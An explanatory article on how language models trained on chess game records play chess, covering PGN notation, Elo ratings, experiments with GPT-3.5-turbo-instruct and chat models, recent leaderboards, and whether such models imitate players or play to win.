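# Chess play in language models trained on game records

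## How a model learns chess from written game records

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Developers train it on existing text, and training rewards only good predictions of what comes next. Databases hold millions of chess games written down move by move, so a language model can learn to continue those too. Some models trained this way play well, although nothing in their training rewards winning. Such a model might choose moves because they lead to a win, or it might produce the moves that the players in such a game record would probably make.

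### The game record

Most databases store games in a format called PGN, which goes back to rec.games.chess' *Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide* (1994), a standard that readers of that internet newsgroup drew up so that chess programs could exchange games. A very short game record looks like this:

```
[White "Player A"]
[Black "Player B"]
[Result "1-0"]
[WhiteElo "900"]
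[BlackElo "850"]

1. e4 e5 2. Bc4 Nc6 3. Qh5 Nf6 4. Qxf7# 1-0
```

The headers, in square brackets, name the players, give the result (1-0 means that White won) and often add the players' ratings. The moves follow in order, starting with White's pawn to the square e4 and Black's pawn to e5. B, N and Q stand for bishop, knight and queen, x marks a capture, and # marks checkmate. Black's third move, which brings out a knight to attack White's queen, loses at once because the queen and bishop both aim at the pawn on f7. Moving a pawn to g6 would have blocked the queen.

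The Portable Game Notation (PGN) standard puts the result in the headers, before the first move, so a model that predicts text from left to right already has the outcome, and perhaps both players' ratings, in its input when it predicts the first move.

### Continuing the record

Models process text in units called tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. The chess models in *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) use an alphabet of 32 characters, so writing "e4" takes two predictions. At each step the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the network to make the token that comes next in the game record more probable. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave it, so a probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of one in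 a hundred gives 4.6.

The result of the game gets no special weight in this sum. Black's losing knight move counts as much as a grandmaster's best move, and a model that gives the losing move a high probability after those headers has predicted well.

*Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) explains that getting a trained model to play takes little more than a short script. The script gives the model the game record up to its turn, reads the continuation as a move, adds the opponent's reply and submits the longer record. The model continues this text literally. In one of Carlini's games, the opponent castled kingside, which PGN writes as O-O, and the model continued with "-O", changing the opponent's move to O-O-O, or queenside castling. Carlini fixed this by adding a space.

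The model receives only the moves played so far, without a board or a list of legal moves. To produce even a legal move, let alone a good one, it must infer whose turn it is and where every piece stands, then pick a piece that can move and a square that piece can legally reach.

How a model responds to a game record also depends on whether the model has been tuned for chat. A completion model continues whatever text it gets, including a game record that stops after "3. Qh5". A chat-tuned model is trained further to answer as an assistant in a dialogue. It receives the record as part of a user's message, so a comment on the game may be as natural a continuation as the next move. The best-known case of strong play, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, is a completion model.

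### The models of 2020 and 2021

The first attempts used GPT-2, a general language model OpenAI released in 2019. Slate Star Codex's *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* (2020) describes a game between the blog's author, an occasional player, and a version of GPT-2 that Shawn Presser had trained on chess games at Gwern Branwen's suggestion. The model played competitively for a while, then gave away its queen. A reader who analysed the game found that the author's opening resembled a standard one, and that the model had replied with moves that were sound in the standard opening but failed in the actual position.

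Later that year, in *The Chess Transformer*, Noever, Ciolino and Kalin (2020) trained a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters on 2.8 million games. About a tenth of its moves were illegal, and a chess library had to filter them out during live play. The model opened well but played worse as the game went on. In 70.9% of the games it generated, the higher-rated player won. This is only weak evidence that the moves followed the ratings, because where a training record included ratings, they stood next to the result at the start of the line, so the model could match the winner to the ratings before writing any moves.

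In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model trained only on moves keeps track of the pieces. They used the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 and trained it from scratch, with no English text. Their notation writes each move as a starting square and an ending square, so they could supply the starting square and check whether the model predicted a legal ending square. It did so 74.0% of the time after training on 15,000 games and 97.7% of the time after training on 200,000. The test positions came from more than fifty moves into games that were not in the training data, so simple recall is unlikely to explain the results.

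Accuracy fell to 91.9% when the researchers named a movable piece other than the one the player had actually moved. Toshniwal and colleagues attributed this to training on real games, in which people move with a purpose. The model was most reliable on moves a human player might plausibly have made.

### Ratings, opponents and temperature

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, and the difference between two ratings predicts the score between the players. A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, from the handbook of the international chess federation, gives a formula that closely approximates the official tables. For a player rated D points above the opponent,

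expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

With D = 200, the power of ten is about 0.316, so the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.316, or about 0.76 points per game. The FIDE (2023) table lists the same figure, with 0.24 for the weaker player. In practice, favourites score slightly less than expected. Sonas (2011), in *The Elo rating system*, analysed 1.54 million rated games and found that players with a 240-point advantage scored about 76%, compared with the table's 80%.

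The website Lichess, whose games are used to train many chess models, uses a related system called Glicko-2. Glicko-2 also estimates how uncertain each rating is, which helps when a model has played only a few hundred games.

A rating also depends on who the opponents were, and the Stockfish project warns that ratings from different pools of opponents are difficult to compare. The problem is acute for language models, whose ratings mean little without details of how they were tested. Frisoni and colleagues reviewed thirteen papers on chess language models and found that only five estimated a rating, and no two of those used the same combination of rating system, type of opponent and number of games. Studies also treat illegal moves differently. Noever and colleagues filtered them out, while Frisoni and colleagues count a game as lost after one illegal move.

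The usual opponent is Stockfish, a free chess program. Its developers describe it as stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware, which also makes it a good judge of other players' moves. For weaker opposition, it has skill levels from 0 to 20. A low level makes it choose an inferior move from its list of candidates more often without shortening its search, so deep calculation alternates with random lapses. Frisoni and colleagues give approximate ratings of 1,320 for level 0, 1,468 for level 1, 2,204 for level 5 and at least 3,200 for level 20, but caution that these vary with the hardware, the version and the time allowed.

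The results also depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how the program picks a move from the probabilities the network outputs. At temperature 1, the program draws at random with exactly those probabilities. A lower temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If three moves have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 78%, 20% and 2%, and near 0 the program picks the first move almost every time. (Most moves take several tokens, and the temperature applies to each token separately, but the effect is much the same.) A model at temperature 1 therefore reproduces the rare mistakes of the players it learned from at about the rate it predicts for them, while near 0 it makes a mistake only where the mistake is the most probable continuation.

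### Two readings of good play

Readers of the 2020 blog post disagreed about whether GPT-2 was competing when it played chess. One argued that it did not compete at all and was "just guessing how the game will continue". After a blunder by its opponent, this reader said, it might continue as if both players were bad. Another asked how anyone could distinguish guessing from competing, since the people in the training games were presumably trying to win.

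The first reader's view is that the model's play is conditional imitation: it produces the move that the players suggested by the text so far would probably make. The alternative is that the model pursues a win. It then chooses moves because they lead to winning, and would choose differently if other moves led there. (Whether skilled prediction might itself count as pursuing a win, under some formal definition of a goal, is a separate problem.)

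Strong players mostly find good moves, so both readings predict the same move in most positions from their games, and ordinary wins provide little evidence for one reading over the other. The predictions differ when the likely move is not the winning one. In the short game above, broken off after "3. Qh5", a conditional imitator should give the losing knight move a substantial probability if the headers list ratings of 900 and 850, since beginners do play it, but almost none if they list ratings of 2500. A model that plays to win should defend against the mate under either set of headers, because the headers don't change the position on the board.

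A bad move alone does not show that the model is imitating, because a player who wants to win but calculates poorly will also blunder. Evidence for imitation has to include some sign that the model could have found the better move, for instance that it plays that move when the same position comes with different headers or a different history.

### What a blunder implies about the player

Headers are one source of information about the players, and the moves are another. If players differ in skill, the best possible prediction of the next move averages over the skill levels that the game so far leaves open:

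P(move | history) = Σ P(move | history, skill) × P(skill | history)

The sum runs over all skill levels. The first factor is the probability that a player of a given skill makes the move in this position, and the second is the probability that the player has that skill, given the record so far. Estimating the second factor from the moves is called skill inference.

Suppose there are only strong and weak players, equally common. Strong players find the best move 80% of the time and weak players 40%. Before any evidence, the predicted chance of the best move is 1/2 × 80% + 1/2 × 40% = 60%. Now the player makes a kind of blunder that strong players make on 2% of their moves and weak players on 10%. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the player is strong are now 1/2 × 2% to 1/2 × 10%, or 1 to 5. The probability that the player is strong therefore drops from 1/2 to 1/6, and the predicted chance of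 the best move on the next turn drops to 1/6 × 80% + 5/6 × 40%, or about 47%.

So one mistake makes further mistakes more probable, even though the predictor's information about good chess has not changed. The estimate of the player's strength recovers slowly. Each best move doubles the odds that the player is strong, and it takes three in a row to bring the probability back above one half (to 8/13). The estimate is more stable if the predictor uses the game's headers. If they put the initial probability of "strong" at 99%, the same blunder lowers it only to about 95%, and the predicted chance of the best move hardly changes.

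The opponent's moves are also evidence of a player's strength, because games usually pair players of similar rating. In an example where both players belong to the same class in 80% of games, White's blunder lowers the probability that Black is strong from 50% to 30%, and the predicted chance that Black finds the best move from 60% to 52%. A conditional imitator playing Black would therefore play slightly worse because its opponent had made a mistake, while a player trying to win would have no such reason to play worse.

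The effect may not change the moves the model plays. At 47%, the best move may still be more probable than any single alternative, and the model would then still play it at a temperature near 0. Conditional imitation predicts that the probabilities will shift, but that the model will play a different move only where the shift changes which move is most probable.

The formula describes an ideal predictor. Training pushes a network towards the same predictions because they have the lowest average penalty, but it does not determine how the network computes them. Frisoni and colleagues built a model whose design resembles the sum. They trained copies of one chess model on the games of individual grandmasters, then joined five of the copies through small added networks that weight each copy according to the game so far. The weights combine the copies' internal computations rather than their final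 move probabilities. Against Stockfish at level 0, the joined model scored 69.7 points out of 100 and the original model scored 54.1.

An ordinary chess model has no built-in part that estimates the players' skill. If it contains such an estimate, training on prediction alone must have produced it, and researchers have to look for it in the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They can use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read one fact from the activations, such as which piece stands on e4 or whether White is a strong player. If the probe succeeds on games outside its training data, the activations contain that fact in a simple form, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers use steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model plays, without retraining it. If a vector that represents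 high skill makes the moves better and its opposite makes them worse, that part of the activations influences the choice of move.

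## GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and the chat models that played worse

Grant Slatton (2023) first tried to build a chess program on GPT-4, a chat-tuned model and the most capable one OpenAI then offered. Slatton expected a rating of about 1,000, but GPT-4 lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead, even with prompts that included a description of the board and instructions to reason step by step. On September 18, 2023, Slatton reported much better play from GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, OpenAI's new text-completion model. On the website Lichess, it easily beat Stockfish at level 4, which Slatton rated at 1,700, and lost respectably at level 5, rated at 2,000. (These are Lichess's levels, not Stockfish's own levels of 0 to 20.) The model attempted no illegal moves, and Slatton estimated its rating at about 1,800.

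The prompt imitated the record of a grandmaster game. Slatton advised others to keep their prompts close to a plain list of moves and leave out board descriptions and requests for reasoning.

Slatton also noticed that after the model blundered, it could still predict the move Stockfish would use to exploit the blunder. A program could therefore consider several moves and have the model predict the reply to each before choosing one. Slatton guessed that even a little of this search would lift the rating above 2,000. The observation fits a model that writes down a plausible move without checking what follows, but it fits almost as well with a player who wants to win, since people often see what is wrong with a move only after they have played it.

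Slatton had entered Stockfish's moves by hand, which kept the number of games small. Adam Karvonen automated the test and had the model play 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4. Karvonen's post, which appears in Slatton's thread, also gives a rating of about 1,800. Of the model's roughly 8,000 moves, 99.7% were legal, and the longest game lasted 147 moves. GPT-4 did much worse, but Rauno, in *Rauno's Shortform*, points out that many of its losses to the instruct model came from illegal moves. Those losses show that GPT-4 lost track of the board or the notation, but they are weak evidence of how well it chooses among legal moves.

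### Acher's ratings and the illegal moves

Mathieu Acher ran the most systematic trial of 2023, described in *Debunking the Chessboard* (Acher, 2023). On a budget of $100, Acher collected 878 games by four OpenAI models against Stockfish at several skill levels and against a program that picks legal moves at random. Acher calculated each model's rating twice from its score against Stockfish and the average rating of the Stockfish levels. The first calculation excluded games with illegal moves, and the second counted every illegal move as a loss.

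| Model | Interface | Games against Stockfish | Games with an illegal move | Rating, legal games only | Rating, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | completion | 439 | 16% | 1,743 | 1,696 |
| GPT-4 | chat | 94 | 32% | 1,371 | 1,305 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | chat | 30 | 93% | none | none |

Acher's overall estimate for the instruct model is 1,750, give or take 50. Temperature affected the rating more than the treatment of illegal moves did. Counting all games, the model reached 1,742 at temperature 0 and 1,519 at temperature 0.8.

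In 53 of the 70 games where the instruct model made an "illegal move", it had written "1-0", the notation for a win by White, or the start of it, almost always while playing Black. Acher had Stockfish evaluate 48 of these positions. Black faced a forced checkmate in 19, White was ahead by the equivalent of more than five pawns in 25, and only four were unclear. This can be called resigning, but it is also how game records normally end, because strong players give up lost games and the result is written after the last move.

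In six more games the model promoted a pawn without naming the new piece, and in five it began writing a comment. That leaves six games, or 1.4%, with a move that the rules forbid, such as jumping over another piece. The model therefore fails in one game out of six or one out of seventy, depending on whether a tester counts the other cases as failures.

Acher's printed prompt also gives the result as "1-0", a win for White, in its headers. If that header stayed in place when the model had Black, the model was continuing a game labeled as a loss for its own side. It still played about equally well with both colors, with a rating across all games of 1,671 as Black and 1,715 as White. This is weak evidence against imitation, because a model imitating the losing side would not have to play badly. A grandmaster can lose a game through one small error.

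Acher also tried a second set of headers, with different names and a less prestigious event, and the model's rating hardly changed (1,752 against 1,742). Acher concluded that there are no magic headers. But both sets described grandmasters, rated 2,885 and 2,812 in the original headers and 2,737 and 2,612 in the altered ones, so the trial did not test how the model plays when the headers describe beginners.

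The model could also handle unusual positions. When Acher opened games with ten random moves, 71 of 73 contained no illegal move, so the model could not have been playing by recalling known games. Acher gave no rating for these games because the random moves usually left one side with a clear advantage. Against the random mover, the model won 44 of the 45 games in which it made no illegal move and drew the other.

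GPT-4's illegal moves were different, in that nearly all were real attempts to move a piece somewhere it could not go. Acher's script helped GPT-4 by completing its pawn promotions, which it did not do for the instruct model. GPT-4 made an illegal move only 0.66% of the time, but over a game of 48 moves, about its average length, that rate gives a 27% chance of at least one. In the games it completed legally, it scored only 4.5 points out of 64.

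The trial changed too many things at once to show that training for chat makes a GPT model worse at a well-defined task, although Acher saw the results as the first solid evidence of this. The instruct model received a game record with headers, while GPT-4 received a message telling it to act as a grandmaster, followed by separate messages with one move in each. The two models also differ in size and training data. A completion interface is evidently not enough for good play, since the trial also included text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI completion model, and 72 of its 73 games contained an illegal move.

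### Dynomight's two comparisons

In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight extended the comparison beyond OpenAI and had 13 models play Stockfish at its lowest setting. Only GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played well. According to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), if an OpenAI model failed to produce a legal move in ten tries, Dynomight substituted a random legal move instead of counting the game as a loss. Random moves hurt a player's results much less than automatic losses do, so forfeits alone don't explain the gap found in 2023.

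Games against Stockfish's lowest level can separate models that can play chess from models that can't, but they are a poor measure of how strong the capable models are. If that level is rated about 1,320, a player rated 1,750 should score 92% against it, and a much stronger player could score at most 8 percentage points more.

Dynomight tested both base models, which have had no tuning after their training on text, and chat-tuned models from the same families. Rauno reports that the difference between the two kinds was small for non-OpenAI models. A reader objected that the comparison was unfair to the base models because Dynomight had prompted them with instructions, while people normally test a base model by giving it a text to complete. The objection is a good one, since Slatton had found that plain game records worked best even for the instruct model.

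In *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, Willison (2024) summarises a follow-up that Dynomight published a week later. With the right prompt, OpenAI's chat-tuned GPT-4o played almost as well as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. Most of the improvement came from putting three examples in the prompt, each pairing an input with a valid move, and having the model repeat the whole game so far before giving its next move.

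Repeating the moves works around the chat format, in which the game is in the user's message. Once the model has copied out the moves, its own answer is an unfinished game record, and it continues that record with the next move, almost as a completion model would.

### Whether chat tuning removes the skill

Dynomight improved GPT-4o's play without changing the network, so the model already had the ability and the usual prompt failed to bring it out. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that chat tuning destroys the ability to play, though the evidence on the older chat models is more mixed.

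Carlini notes that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is instruction-tuned, which means OpenAI trained it further to carry out written requests. It lacks only the chat format, so the 2023 comparison was not between an untuned model and its tuned siblings, as it is often described. OpenAI has not published how the model's weights relate to those of GPT-3.5-turbo, or what chess data either model was trained on. There is no sign that the instruct model's tuning rewarded good chess moves, but nobody outside the company can rule it out.

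Boris Power of OpenAI wrote on Twitter in 2023 that nothing had been published but that the rating was "around 1800". Power gave no games or method to support the figure, which Slatton took to refer to GPT-4. If an untuned GPT-4 played at that level, then the chat version lost hundreds of points through its tuning, its format or both.

*Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, a paper from an AI safety training programme, reports how often GPT-3.5-turbo made illegal moves. The researchers stopped real games at random points and asked for the next move at temperature 1. Some prompts put the whole game so far into one message, while others spread it over a conversation with one move per message. Among the prompts that nearly always produced something in the form of a chess move, roughly 5% to a little over 25% of moves were illegal, depending on the prompt. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct,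 given a game record, made illegal moves about 0.25% of the time as Black and 0.1% as White.

The researchers then fine-tuned the chat model, training it further on good chess moves, separately for each prompt. The versions that saw the game in one message ended up playing much alike, while those that saw one move per message remained clearly worse. None of the fine-tuned models made legal moves as reliably as the instruct model.

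The researchers measured the quality of each legal move by how much it worsened the position, in Stockfish's evaluation, compared with the move Stockfish would have played. By this measure, they could not confidently distinguish the chat model with its best prompts from the instruct model. The chat model therefore seems to have lost much of its reliability in producing legal moves but perhaps little of its ability to choose good ones.

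The instruct model had an advantage in this study unrelated to chat, because its game record had headers that named two of the world's best players and listed the model's side as the winner. The chat prompts had no headers. Commenters also doubted that the fine-tuning was thorough enough to support the study's title. One suggested that OpenAI's service probably adjusts only a small set of added weights and that more data might have closed the gap. Another thought the result might be peculiar to GPT-3.5 and chess, because the model had probably been trained on a huge number of games in a single notation.

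Small changes to the prompt's wording had large and sometimes odd effects. Examples helped a great deal in Dynomight's follow-up, but a line of sample answers made the chat model much worse in the fine-tuning study. One sample, "aRxd3#", was written incorrectly (a rook from the a-file capturing on d3 with checkmate is "Raxd3#"), and none of the samples came with a game. These flaws may be why the samples did harm, though the researchers did not test this.

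The layout of the moves matters even without examples. The forum post *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* describes a prompt that tells ChatGPT to play as a grandmaster and gives it the complete game so far at every turn. With this prompt, ChatGPT had a rating of about 1,000 and made consistently legal moves for the first 20 to 30 moves, after which its play tended to break down.

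A model that imitates the kind of player the text suggests should play differently in different formats. A game record with headers usually comes from a serious game, while a chat in which somebody types one move at a time could be anything, including a beginner's first attempt. A player who wanted to win would play the same move in either format. However, the illegal moves suggest a simpler cause than imitation. Weak human players make bad moves but rarely illegal ones, so a model imitating them would rarely make illegal moves either. More likely, the network works out the position less accurately when the moves arrive in an unfamiliar format, which would hurt its play whether it was imitating or trying to win.

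In the fine-tuning study, GPT-3.5-turbo did markedly better when the unfinished game came from players rated 1,800 or more on Lichess than when it came from players below 1,400. This would be expected if the model infers the players' skill and imitates it, because weak moves earlier in the game would make a weak next move more probable. But games between weak players also lead to messier positions, where good moves may be harder to find. Separating these explanations would require keeping the position fixed and changing only the history.

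### More chess in the training data

OpenAI's only disclosure about its chess data is in a December 2023 paper on supervising strong models with weaker ones, which Willison quotes. The company wrote that GPT-4's training text included games in PGN, and that it had kept only games with players rated 1,800 or higher. Somebody at OpenAI had therefore deliberately prepared chess data. Given how GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct plays, it is a reasonable guess that it learned from the same collection.

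The data would explain why the models that played well in 2023 and 2024 all came from one company, and why base and chat-tuned models from other companies differed little. If a base model has seen too few games to learn to play well, chat tuning has no skill to remove or hide, and both versions lose. The small difference in those companies' models is therefore poor evidence that chat tuning doesn't hurt play.

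OpenAI's chat models also did better than Anthropic's on chess puzzles. *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) tested each model on the same 1,000 positions, given as short text descriptions. GPT-4o solved 50.1% of them and GPT-4 solved 19.5%. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, solved 7.2% and answered with an illegal move 46.4% of the time. All three models are chat-tuned and had the same task, so neither the tuning nor the format alone explains the difference between the companies.

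Training data cannot be the whole explanation either, because GPT-4 was trained on the filtered games and still made an illegal move in a third of Acher's games. The evidence best fits the explanation that a model needs both enough game records in training and a prompt that resembles them. Text-davinci-003 was given game records to complete, but its training data probably contained too little chess. GPT-4 had enough chess in its training data but received the moves of each game in pieces through a chat. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct apparently had both, and GPT-4o played nearly as well once Dynomight had it write out the game record.

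The instruct model's rating of about 1,800 does not show that it plays like a typical player from its data, even though the threshold for that data was also 1,800. The threshold was a minimum, so the average player in the collection was stronger, and OpenAI did not say which rating system it meant.

The filter affects what one can learn from the model about imitation. A model imitates weak players well only if it has read their games. If most of its game records came from good club players or better, it has few examples of very bad play to continue from, even after a clumsy opening. Steady play after a mistake could then result from the choice of training games rather than from an aim to win.

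### Rankings in late 2026

New experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct are probably no longer possible. Killed by OpenAI, an unofficial tracker, lists it among the last GPT-3.5 models due for shutdown, at an age of almost three years. The model dates from September 2023, which puts the shutdown in 2026. According to OpenAI's documentation, a model no longer accepts requests through the standard interface after its shutdown.

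Its results still stand out in current rankings. chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* had these figures in November 2026, among some 140 entries:

| Model (reasoning setting) | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Moves legal at first try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2,243 | 2,038 to 2,449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 2,178 | 1,973 to 2,384 | 18 | 99.7% |
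| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1,996 | 1,895 to 2,096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1,867 | 1,637 to 2,098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1,643 | 1,545 to 1,741 | 118 | 99.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | 1,587 | 1,416 to 1,758 | 23 | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 1,072 | 882 to 1,261 | 62 | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (none) | 645 | 534 to 757 | 68 | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 | 86.9% |
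| GPT-3.5-turbo | −500 | −588 to −412 | 299 | 47.8% |

The models that rank above GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct in this table are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Among models that answer directly, the 2023 model still ranks first, about a thousand points ahead of GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off.

The ranking described in chessbenchllm gives a model the current position in two forms, along with the moves so far, the opponent's last move and the model's own earlier reasoning. A model gets a warning for its first illegal move and loses the game for its second. The scale is based on engines with known Lichess ratings and on a player that picks random legal moves, whose rating is set at 400. GPT-4 rates below the random player because it forfeits so many games through illegal moves. Ratings have no minimum, so they can fall below zero.

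The instruct model's 1,643 cannot be compared directly with Acher's 1,750 because the opponents and rating scales differ.

Other tests of recent models disagree widely. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, had each model play 32 games against eight engines and fitted the results to Lichess ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out at 2,201, close to its rating on chessbenchllm. GPT-5.6 Sol came out at 2,071, almost 500 points above its rating there, with the same reasoning setting. (A specialised model by Bhaskar and colleagues, which joins a small language model to a strong chess network, reached 2,697.)

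A separate ranking with a similar name, *ChessBench* (2026), had Gemini 3.1 Pro in first place in July 2026 with a rating of only 1,149. It also publishes a legality score, which is the share of legal moves multiplied by the share of games without an illegal move. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.81, so up to 19% of its games contained an illegal move. Help with the rules can have such a large effect that a rating reflects the test almost as much as the model. When Claude Opus received a list of the legal moves, the share of its moves that were legal rose from 8% to 73%.

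The longest-running comparison began in 2024, when Maxim Saplin had chat-tuned models play Black against an opponent that moved at random. None of them won a game, while a random player with White beat another random player 10.5% of the time. Saplin wrote that it was "as if an LLM had no goal to win". The set-up may explain the results more simply. At each turn the model had to ask for the board or the legal moves through a dialogue, and it never saw the moves already played. It therefore had no game record to continue, which is what the instruct model does well.

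Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues later extended the test to more than 50 models in *LLM CHESS* (2025). Only the strongest reasoning models reliably beat the random mover, even though all could ask for the legal moves, and results again varied widely with the form of the conversation. An earlier version of the paper rated OpenAI's reasoning model o3, at its low setting, at 758 against a chess engine. The accompanying *LLM Chess Leaderboard* describes 2025 as the year reasoning models learned both to follow the procedure and to play. Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, began using chess to compare language models that August, The Spectator reported.

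### Why reasoning models are different evidence

Reasoning accounts for much of the recent progress. On chessbenchllm, GPT-5.2 rated 427 points higher with high reasoning than without reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.5 went from 175 without it to 1,010 with it. More reasoning does not always help, as GPT-5.5 rated 523 at its low setting and 378 at its high one.

These models can beat GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, but their play is weak evidence of what a model learns from game records alone, because developers also train them with reinforcement learning. In this training, a model attempts tasks and its successful attempts are made more likely. The tasks include math and programming problems with answers a computer can check. Even if none of them is a chess game, this training rewards finding solutions that work, unlike training to predict the next word of a text.

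Written reasoning also changes how a model plays. A reasoning model can list several moves, work out the opponent's reply to each and reject those that lose a piece. Slatton proposed adding this search from outside the model. If a reasoning model rejects the most natural move because that move loses, this is evidence that the model is pursuing a win, but it may have learned to do so through reinforcement learning. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct wrote its move immediately, in a handful of tokens, and a game cost about four cents. It had to do any analysis of the position inside the network while predicting the next few characters of a game record.

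## Positions where the likely move is not the winning move

Carlini wrote that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct "is not playing to win" and only continues the game record in the most probable way. Ordinary games can't show whether this is true, because the most probable move is usually also a good one, so Carlini looked for situations where the two might differ.

### The Bongcloud

The Bongcloud is a joke opening. After 1. e4 e5, White moves the king one square forward with 2. Ke2. The king then blocks White's queen and bishop, and White can no longer castle, which normally takes the king to safety. Black's sensible reply is to bring out a piece, as in any other opening.

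Carlini gave the model the Bongcloud opening (1. e4 e5 2. Ke2) under headers that named Garry Kasparov (2,900) as White and Magnus Carlsen (2,800) as Black and listed the result as a draw. The model played 2... Ke7, which copies White's mistake and is one of the worst moves available. Carlini guessed that people who play the Bongcloud are usually joking and that their opponents often join in. Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura both played it in a 2021 online game, then moved their kings back and forth until the game was drawn.

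A model rated about 1,750 can find a normal developing move, and it is very unlikely to have lost track of the pieces after three moves in total. Imitation is therefore the most natural explanation. The headers may have contributed, since Carlsen's name and the drawn result both match the famous joke game. However, Carlini reported only one prompt. Copying the Bongcloud also does not lose by force, because it leaves both kings equally misplaced.

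In a game posted in the comments on *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, the model lost because it copied its opponent's king moves. The commenter played White on parrotchess, a website that let visitors play against the model, and walked the king from e2 through e3, f3 and g3 to h3. The model's king mirrored every step and ended up on h6. Each side then brought out a knight, and White gave checkmate on move nine. This is an anecdote from somebody looking for funny games.

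### The same board after a different history

Carlini's other test used chess puzzles. Lichess publishes about 3.5 million, each with a position from a real game, the winning moves and a link to the game. The model needs a game record, so Carlini searched about 0.1% of Lichess's games and matched several thousand puzzles to the games they came from. For each puzzle, a program gave the model the record up to the puzzle's position, then added the opponent's reply after each of the model's moves until the solution was complete. The model failed the puzzle if it made any wrong or illegal move.

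The model's results were uneven. In a puzzle rated 2,600, it found a capture that seemed to lose its queen but in fact won. Slatton had also seen the model let an opponent promote a pawn in a game where the new piece could not prevent checkmate. Yet it failed some trivial puzzles, including one where it only had to push the right pawn.

Carlini then gave the same positions new histories, using a program called proofgame that constructs a legal series of moves from the start of a game to a given position. These moves can be absurd. In Carlini's example, a player loses the queen to a pawn while trying to promote a pawn to a knight. The final board is the same as in the real game, so the solution is also the same. With the absurd histories, the model did only about half as well.

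A program that chooses from the board alone would do equally well with both histories. Its input consists of the pieces' squares, whose turn it is and a few details such as castling rights, all of which are the same after either history. The program therefore chooses the same move or, if it chooses partly at random, gives each move the same probability.

Carlini knew of no other chess program that depended on the history in this way. But Siu and Istead (2026) point out in *UniMaia* that the networks of Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source program, receive a fixed number of earlier positions along with the current one. Their choices could therefore also vary with the history, though only with its last few moves, whereas a language model has to work out the board from the whole record.

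Carlini offers two explanations for the lower score. The model may infer from the absurd moves that the players are weak, and produce the moves weak players would make. Or the strange record may break its tracking of the board, so that it chooses a move for the wrong position. Only the first explanation would be evidence of imitation, because a model that chose moves in order to win would also fail if it had the pieces on the wrong squares.

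### How to separate skill inference from broken tracking

Carlini's score counts both illegal moves and bad legal moves as failures, so it does not distinguish a model that has lost track of the board from one that imitates weak players. Counting the two kinds of failure separately would help. The first model should make more illegal moves, as well as moves that would be good if some piece stood elsewhere. The second should mostly make legal moves, and its mistakes should resemble those that people make.

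One could also ask the model to write down the board. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) describes a benchmark by Cooper (2025) in which a language model must turn a list of moves into an exact description of the final position. If a model did this equally well after real and absurd histories but still solved half as many puzzles after the absurd ones, a failure to track the board would be an unlikely explanation for the drop. Failure on the benchmark would be harder to interpret, since a model might track the board well enough to play but describe it badly.

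The best experiment would keep the board fixed and vary the players' apparent skill separately from the strangeness of the record. Some positions occur in ordinary games at many levels, often by different routes, so a researcher could compare a history containing typical beginners' mistakes with one in which both sides played well. If the model infers skill, it should play worse after the beginners' history, whereas if unusual records break its tracking of the board, there should be little difference, because neither history is unusual. The researcher could also make a good history stranger without making it much worse, for example by having both players move a knight out and back. If that alone halved the score, broken tracking would be the better explanation.

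Adam Karvonen later ran a related test on a small chess model, changing its internal estimate of player skill in games that opened with random moves. The evidence for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is indirect.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, found that strange histories can make a chess model much less reliable. They trained a network with 86 million parameters on 16 million Lichess games and had it continue games against an opponent that moved at random. The network always played its most probable move. When the games began with openings from the training data, it made an illegal move in 10.7% of them. When they began with random legal moves, the share was higher:

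| Random opening moves per player | Games with an illegal move by the network |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.4% |
| 20 | 36.0% |
| 30 | 49.5% |

The share reached 86.4% after the longest random openings when the opponent looked for the moves most likely to provoke an illegal reply. When the opponent instead played the moves to which the network gave the highest probability, the share was 35.1% after the longest random openings and 28.7% after familiar ones.

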